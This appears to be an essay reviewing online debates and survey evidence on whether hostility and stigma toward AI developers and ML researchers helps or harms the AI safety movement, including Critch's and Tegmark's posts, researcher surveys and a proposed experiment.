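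Critch guessed that perhaps hundreds of people were promoting enmity around AI to some degree. Many of his examples came from private conversations with activists, which he thought impolite to reveal, so readers cannot check them. His public example was a post on X in which, according to Critch, Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted that they would. He was also surprised that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether saying this to a military leader was helpful.

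A commenter who was apparently Critch added that Yudkowsky had been promoting enmity toward both Hegseth and Amodei, so the supposed warning mostly set the two camps against each other. Another commenter reread the post and thought Yudkowsky was addressing politicians in general. Yudkowsky had written that they had "crushed" a competitor of Altman's, and that Altman now looked less important because he too would have to take orders from the administration. On that reading, Yudkowsky was telling political leaders that AI companies already saw them as an obstacle. He may have meant the warning sincerely and still have made the two sides more hostile.

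### When only one side is hostile

One commenter accepted that mutual enmity nearly always harms both sides, but pointed out that when only one group treats the other as an enemy, the friendly group may do worse than if it fought back. People who promote enmity often believe they belong to the friendly group. Another commenter thought the harm was "half the point", because fighting back gives an opponent who had been attacking with impunity a reason to negotiate. If the opponent still refuses, everyone loses. The commenter counted that as a win too, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent a catastrophe.

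A further reply described a situation closer to that of capabilities researchers. In it, one group is doing something harmful in the mistaken belief that it will help, and anger would rouse the people in danger more effectively than calm disagreement. Promoting enmity could then benefit the people in danger, even though nobody meant them harm. The commenter who had raised one-sided enmity answered that it would make it harder to show the first group its mistake. The people in danger would also spend effort on hostile acts that achieved nothing, and the first group might fight back and win.

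There is at least some evidence of one-sided hostility from AI companies, such as Brockman's donation to the campaign against regulation, but most individual researchers have done nothing comparable. The argument is therefore a better reason for campaigners to fight the companies' lobbying than to treat their employees as enemies.

### Truthfulness and tact

One commenter thought Critch's advice would distort discussion even though it did not ask anyone to lie. The commenter gave the example of Amodei and Altman, writing that their relationship obviously went beyond ordinary conflict and competition to anyone who knew the history. Policymakers attend summits, and researchers write plans, on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other business leaders. If that assumption is false, people who tactfully keep quiet let those plans go ahead. The commenter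 also feared that a community which optimises for anything besides the truth, even slightly, will lose people's trust.

This is a good objection to staying silent, but Critch had asked for less than silence. Someone can tell a policymaker that two executives distrust each other, and explain which plans this would disrupt, without announcing on social media that the executives want to destroy each other. Another commenter raised a different problem with tact, arguing that if people will not even call those who might kill everyone the enemy, nobody will believe they are as worried as they say. But a person can sound worried without using that word. In 2023, Soares called capabilities work severely harmful while politely asking researchers to stop.

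### Condemning the work and condemning the person

The longest exchange under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* began when a commenter compared AI developers to a person attempting murder. The commenter wrote that nobody looks for a mutually beneficial arrangement with a murderer, because the murderer belongs in prison. The commenter added that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies" if they will not stop voluntarily.

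Someone replied that a developer may be doing something others ought to stop without being someone who values killing and would carry on after getting everything else they wanted. The replier feared that some developers would accept the label of murderer and feel free to do other terrible things, and that people who might have talked them out of the work would stop trying. The first commenter answered that it would still be a win if harsh words made someone quit and then misbehave in some other way, because pushing toward superintelligence was one of the worst things a person could do. But the replier was more worried about developers who would accept the label and keep going.

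Neither had evidence about how developers respond to such accusations. The prediction that other people would stop talking to developers is easier to believe, because it doesn't depend on how developers would react. People who think a developer is like a murderer would probably see little point in a friendly conversation over lunch.

Others thought the comparison was dangerous. One commenter would have supported laws to imprison people who got rich by building AGI, but thought the first commenter was vaguely threatening violence. The first commenter replied that it was not "prudent" to threaten anyone at the time, but that people should be able to discuss fighting, including non-violent resistance. The original comment was about prison, so it was not a threat. But the first commenter rejected threats only as imprudent, which is the kind of answer that alarmed critics after the April attack.

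The first commenter eventually agreed that the analogy could cause confusion and replaced the murderer with a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. This comparison is better because the scientist need not want anyone to die. Someone had asked under the post for examples of people successfully calming talk of enmity around AI, and nobody seems to have offered one. The edit is a small example, although the first commenter continued to call developers enemies.

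One user reported strongly downvoting a comment, apparently the one with the murder comparison, and was alarmed that everyone else's votes gave it a score of 18 and slight agreement. Another user thought LessWrong was divided over whether to call AI developers murderers. Critch's post reached a score of 35, while his 2023 post about OpenAI had 268. The lower score may mean his view had become less popular, but the two posts made different arguments.

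### Whether the word "evil" repels researchers

A participant who thought LessWrong had become too radical distinguished someone who builds a technology to kill everyone from someone who builds it because they disagree about the risk. The participant argued that calling the second person evil repels many AI researchers, who become less willing to listen to people who consider them evil and are "probably not averse to killing them". The last remark was unfair to the other commenters, since none of them had proposed killing anyone. The participant also gave no example of a researcher who had stopped listening. But the fear of murder in the 2017 thread evidently still affected how people imagined the relationship between AI researchers and the safety community.

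A commenter, apparently the one who had made the murder comparison, called it "an insane request" to put researchers' feelings above not being killed. Someone replied that anyone who wants to survive should care about those feelings, because people resist being told they are murderers before they have seen why the work is dangerous. The commenter answered that the message was not for researchers. They argued that someone would always be willing to do the work for tens of millions of dollars, so persuading one researcher to quit would gain only the difference in ability between that person and their replacement. The commenter wanted a movement strong enough to stop all the researchers.

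The main disagreement behind the exchange is whether safety depends on persuading researchers or on persuading voters and governments. Insulting researchers is foolish in the first case and may be acceptable in the second. But the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway also helps the researchers, because it implies that each of them adds little to the danger. A person who relies on this argument can still blame researchers for their willingness to take part, but can't easily blame each one for the whole catastrophe.

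Some commenters had not given up on persuasion. One offered to talk kindly with anyone doing or considering capabilities research. Another cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. The discussion then turned to whether such a person must have deliberately convinced himself or could just have a convenient blind spot. The blind spot is the more charitable explanation, and it would make him hard to persuade but would not make him an enemy.

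### Tegmark's two camps

In a LessWrong post, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps based on the policies they favor. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They usually think somebody will inevitably build it and their own company or country should get there first. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable or fatal. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

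People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark thought a 2025 statement supporting a ban on unsafe or unwanted superintelligence separated them. He personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign it, and none did.

Tegmark's division does not fully match the one between AI companies and everyone else. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would sign but feared the effect on his career. Tegmark invited others in that position to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. Anyone who treats all AI company employees as the enemy would overlook such people. Tegmark was also describing Camp A from the outside, and someone who takes a safety job because they expect others to build superintelligence anyway may not see this as joining a race.

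Opinions also vary too much to fit into two camps. One EA Forum user was dismayed to conclude that most of the effective altruism movement was in Camp A, and no longer really identified with it as a result. Another user responded with a poll of 39 people on the forum. Of those, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached, 31% preferred some other regulation, and only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first user replied that the poll had missed the people who control the movement's money. Both could be right, because 39 volunteers on a forum are not a representative sample of the movement or of its donors.

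### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

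People who agree with Critch can say that these were the arrangements he hoped for. More than a thousand people whom some campaigners had dismissed as enemies signed a letter about pacing, and the heads of two rival companies supported some of the same measures. If the safety community had driven such people away, it might have lost allies inside the companies when it needed them.

Alfour's supporters can point out that years of friendship had not slowed the companies down, and that the companies offered concessions only after the public had become more hostile and campaigners better organised. His view allows for agreements with enemies, since he thought they become more willing to negotiate when the other side has some power. His supporters could also doubt how much Amodei had conceded, since a company can let evaluators in and keep building, and a slower race toward superintelligence may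 still belong in Camp A.

Neither the letter nor the essay shows what caused the change or how many people changed their minds. Some employees may have held the same opinion for years and signed only because so many colleagues were signing, as Tegmark's contact might have done. Others may have been responding to the growing abilities of the models they worked on. Executives could have been worried about regulation, competitors or their own safety after April. Crediting either friendliness or hostility would require asking the signatories when they formed their opinions and whom they had been listening to. The letter also counts employees, not capabilities researchers specifically, so it cannot establish what the researchers at the centre of the dispute think.

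With Altman's reply, he and Amodei had publicly agreed on at least one measure by September, so any personal enmity between them had not prevented all agreement. They may still dislike each other as much as the commenter believed, and any plan that relies on their goodwill may fail.

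## What is known about the effects on ML researchers

There is little direct evidence of how hostility affects ML researchers. Several studies have examined their views on AI risk, but none of the best-known ones was designed to find out whether people worried about AI had insulted, shunned or threatened them. People who object to hostility say that it makes researchers afraid, keeps them out of discussions about AI risk and makes them dismiss the arguments. Ngo, for example, expected a more activist safety community to drive away talented researchers. People who favour stigma hope that it will push researchers out of capabilities work.

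### Fear for personal safety

News coverage of the OpenAI lockdown in November 2025 and the attack of April 2026 focused much more on what the company and the police did than on how researchers felt. The most direct accounts of fear are still the two from the 2017 LessWrong thread, one of them second-hand. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI company staff about their safety since the attack.

Research on other fields suggests how fear can affect a career. For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), Doerfler, Forte and colleagues interviewed 17 academics, students, journalists and activists about online harassment over their work. Most worked on subjects such as race, gender, crime or extremism, though four came from computer science departments. Doerfler and colleagues began with personal contacts who had experienced harassment, then asked for referrals and approached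 people in the news. The interviews can therefore show what harassment does to some people, but not how many researchers experience it.

Two participants, who were a postdoc and a PhD student when they were harassed, later became faculty members and deliberately avoided the kind of work that had provoked the harassment. A computer science professor had worked only on dull topics until getting a secure job. Another computer scientist ran a risky project alone to keep students out of it. Researchers also found it hard to hide, because universities often publish their office and email addresses and young academics need to be visible to get jobs.

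The same could happen in machine learning, but it would not necessarily slow AI down. A frightened researcher might switch to a narrow application such as reading X-rays, which campaigners would welcome. Or they might leave a university for a company that offers security guards and publishes little, and then do more capabilities research with less outside scrutiny.

### Withdrawal from safety discussions

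The anonymous programmer's testimony from 2017 is still the clearest first-person account of hostility driving someone away from the subject of AI risk.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He objected to the assumptions behind the questions, which isn't evidence that anyone had treated him badly. But his use of "doomer" suggests that he may also have disliked the people who hold those assumptions.

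His refusal illustrates a problem with all the surveys. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey answered. If people who dislike the safety community are more likely to ignore its questionnaires, the results will make researchers seem friendlier than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that different wordings of a question can produce very different answers.

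Some people who feel hurt by the criticism remain willing to discuss it. The anxious OpenAI employee from 2021 still favoured open discussion, and LeCun kept arguing with safety advocates in public for years despite the rudeness Critch described.

Many ML researchers may also be absent from these discussions for reasons unrelated to hostility. Someone who has always published at ML conferences and never reads LessWrong hasn't withdrawn from these discussions. Celia Ford wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI, that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual world outside academia. One reader thought Ford exaggerated the separation, saying that most participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference.

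### Refusal to take the arguments seriously

Recent surveys do not support the 2017 commenter's claim that most ML researchers saw people worried about superintelligence as cranks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the newest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About 72% wanted more AI safety research.

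These questions were about beliefs, and AI Impacts collected the answers almost a year before the OpenAI lockdown, so the answers cannot show how researchers reacted to the threats and attacks. The typical estimate of the risk rose despite the arguments over stigma in 2023 and 2024, though it might have risen further without them. The survey probably included too few researchers from the frontier companies, whom campaigners criticise most, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

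Researchers can also take the risk seriously and disagree with the safety community about what to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

Most researchers also worry more about immediate social problems than about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of AI researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand and found that most were about these more immediate problems. Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently in the same survey, named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can, without contradiction, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still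 worry more about fake news, but may find it strange to hear that only one of these problems matters.

There is a little evidence from after the firebombing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers from early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to slow development and those who wanted to stop it counted together. The sample is small, and alarming news about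 AI systems that summer could have outweighed any harm the attack did to the safety community's reputation.

Interviews provide more detail about why researchers reject the arguments. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major ML conferences. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, and *"AI Risk Discussions" website* announced the release of 83 transcripts. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid, while 40 gave only other answers.

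The sceptics commonly objected to the argument itself, saying that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of development or catch them in testing. Gates did not ask about hostility, although one question gave researchers an opening to mention it. In a seminar announcement, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Gates as asking what attitudes researchers would want their colleagues to have toward AI.

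Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers Gates followed up with said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are the best figures available on whether talking to ML researchers changes their minds. Gates thought that coming across as noticeably friendly and having the right credentials had probably helped. But the study had no comparison group with a rude interviewer, and people may tell a friendly interviewer that the conversation mattered more than it did.

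Gates also helped run a small study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (December 2022), in which about 28 ML researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. They preferred technical pieces, mostly by ML researchers. A series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, Gates's own talk second, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power last. In their comments, participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. A reader pointed out that the less popular pieces were also the most direct about existential risk, so researchers may have disliked the conclusion as well as the style.

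Marius Hobbhahn had a similar experience as a student in Germany. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he estimates that he had between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they strongly disliked alarmism and took him less seriously if he began by talking about extinction. Some suspected that people who talked about extinction wanted attention. The few professors he spoke to were the most dismissive, perhaps because their status depended on their existing work, or because they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing.

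Hobbhahn's experience suggests that the prediction of extinction alone puts some researchers off, since he was not accusing his listeners of anything. An accusation might put off many more, but he did not test that.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned people to different arguments. Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics he emailed after finding their papers at a leading ML conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four passages, then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction, served as the comparison. Field found no statistically significant difference in how the passages changed people's opinions.

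This result is uncertain because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a comparison of their final answers would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations. Field asked everyone the same questions twice, which makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but he could still have missed a moderate effect from an argument.

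About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Many were unfamiliar with the safety literature, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also be reversed, since researchers who dislike the safety community have little reason to read its work. Field wrote that the online debate had begun to turn "tribal", with people calling one another doomers and accelerationists,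 but did not ask respondents whether this had affected them.

Some people in AI safety think their own movement has put others off. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Interviewers asked what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theory, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. There was no consensus, and some experts named the opposite kind of mistake, supporting the leading AI companies. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many of the experts criticised it. The question did not mention hostility, and the answers are opinions about outsiders from people who accept that AI is an existential risk.

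### Leaving or avoiding capabilities work

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. This was capabilities work, so his is one of the clearest cases of a capabilities researcher quitting over the danger of AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his announcement that neither company was acting responsibly. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

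Coxon's reasons resemble what critics of the companies had said for years, and their arguments may have influenced him. But in the statements these outlets quote, he did not say anyone had shamed him into leaving. If he was right about Anthropic, convincing researchers of the danger isn't enough to make them stop, because many already believe in it and stay.

After Coxon accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, other company employees supported him in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Coxon's accusation was as harsh as much of what outsiders had said, but colleagues may accept it more readily from someone who has done the same work and given up the job. However, Hubinger's remark was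 about the danger of AI, and he may have held the same opinion before Coxon resigned.

Palisade Research, an AI risk non-profit, then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania), the interviewers asked why people stayed at companies they considered dangerous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety staff were over-represented. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding safety staff than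 for understanding the capabilities researchers whom campaigners most want to reach.

Hobbhahn found that even academics who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they worked on. They had to publish to get their next job, and they knew moving into safety could harm their careers. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound like safety. Stigma might increase this relabelling without changing the work, especially if critics exempt anyone whose stated purpose is safety, as Soares did in 2023.

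The reasons people give for their career choices could hide an effect of stigma. People who quit because their friends disapproved may prefer to say they quit on principle, and people who avoided capabilities jobs from the start rarely say so publicly. The two academics who changed subjects after harassment show that hostility can push people out of a line of research. No comparable account from a capabilities researcher is well known, but nobody has looked for one systematically.

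### Experiments on radical flanks

Some supporters of harsher tactics argue that radicals make moderates more persuasive. The claim has experimental support from other movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. The researchers kept the description of this group the same and varied the aims and tactics of another group in the same movement.

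Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. Simpson and colleagues explained the increased support as a contrast effect, in which the moderates looked less radical beside the other group, so participants identified with them more. But in earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, reduced support for the movements that used them.

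The effect may not carry over to ML researchers. Most participants in the experiments were bystanders judging groups that were not criticising them. A researcher whom one safety advocate has called a murderer is the target, and may become wary of all safety advocates. The effect could still occur if the researcher then met someone like Byrnes, who would seem reasonable by comparison.

Participants also read about two clearly separate groups, and moderates can benefit from a contrast with radicals only if their audience notices it. In the AI safety community, moderates and radicals write on the same forums, go to the same parties and are sometimes the same people. In 2017, the anonymous programmer blamed the whole rationalist community for what a few people had said.

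Another difference is that the participants only had to say how they felt about a group soon after reading about it. For ML researchers, the important question is whether they will review a safety paper fairly, take a job on a safety team or abandon a project. They make such decisions over years, often among people they know, and one bad encounter with a future colleague could matter more than an impression of the movement.

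### Separating the messenger from the message

The existing studies mostly cannot show whether researchers who dismiss a warning about AI are reacting to the argument or to the person making it. In the study of reading material, for example, participants knew who had written each piece. They preferred Steinhardt to Carlsmith, but the pieces differed in argument and style as well as author, so any of these could explain the preference. All participants also received the pieces in the same order, so earlier pieces could have affected reactions to later ones.

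A better study would show two groups of ML researchers the same argument, attributed to a different person in each group. If researchers rated it 5 out of 7 when it was attributed to an ML professor and 3 when it was attributed to a campaigner who has called AI developers murderers, the two-point gap would measure dislike of the campaigner. If both groups rated it 3, the problem would be the argument itself. The study could avoid lying to participants by using a statement that both people had signed.

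The study should also vary the tone separately. Some participants could read only that capabilities research is dangerous, while others could also read that the people who do it are to blame. Two names and two tones would make four versions. Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two versions would take about 175 people for each, or 700 in all. If one in ten people responded and about a fifth of them dropped out, as in Field's survey, the study would need roughly 9,000 invitations, less than half the number AI Impacts sent.

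A study that looks only at answers will miss researchers who, like Dietterich, decline to take part. The experiment could include them by sending half the invitations from a university department and half from an AI safety organisation. A lower response rate for the second half would be a sign of dislike or distrust.

The study would also have to record participants' backgrounds. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that researchers were more sympathetic to alignment if they had five years' experience or less, or had already thought a lot about advanced AI. The same insult might alienate a senior professor and worry a student into changing subjects, and an average would hide both reactions. To find out whether people act on their opinions, the study could, for example, offer participants a place at a safety workshop and count how many accept.

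Threatening people in an experiment would be unethical, so studying the effects of threats would require a confidential survey. It would ask researchers what had happened to them, when, and who they thought was responsible. It would need to follow the same people for several years, because researchers who publicly dismiss AI risk probably attract more abuse than those who keep quiet. A single survey might find that researchers who had received abuse were more dismissive, even if they had been just as dismissive before the abuse.
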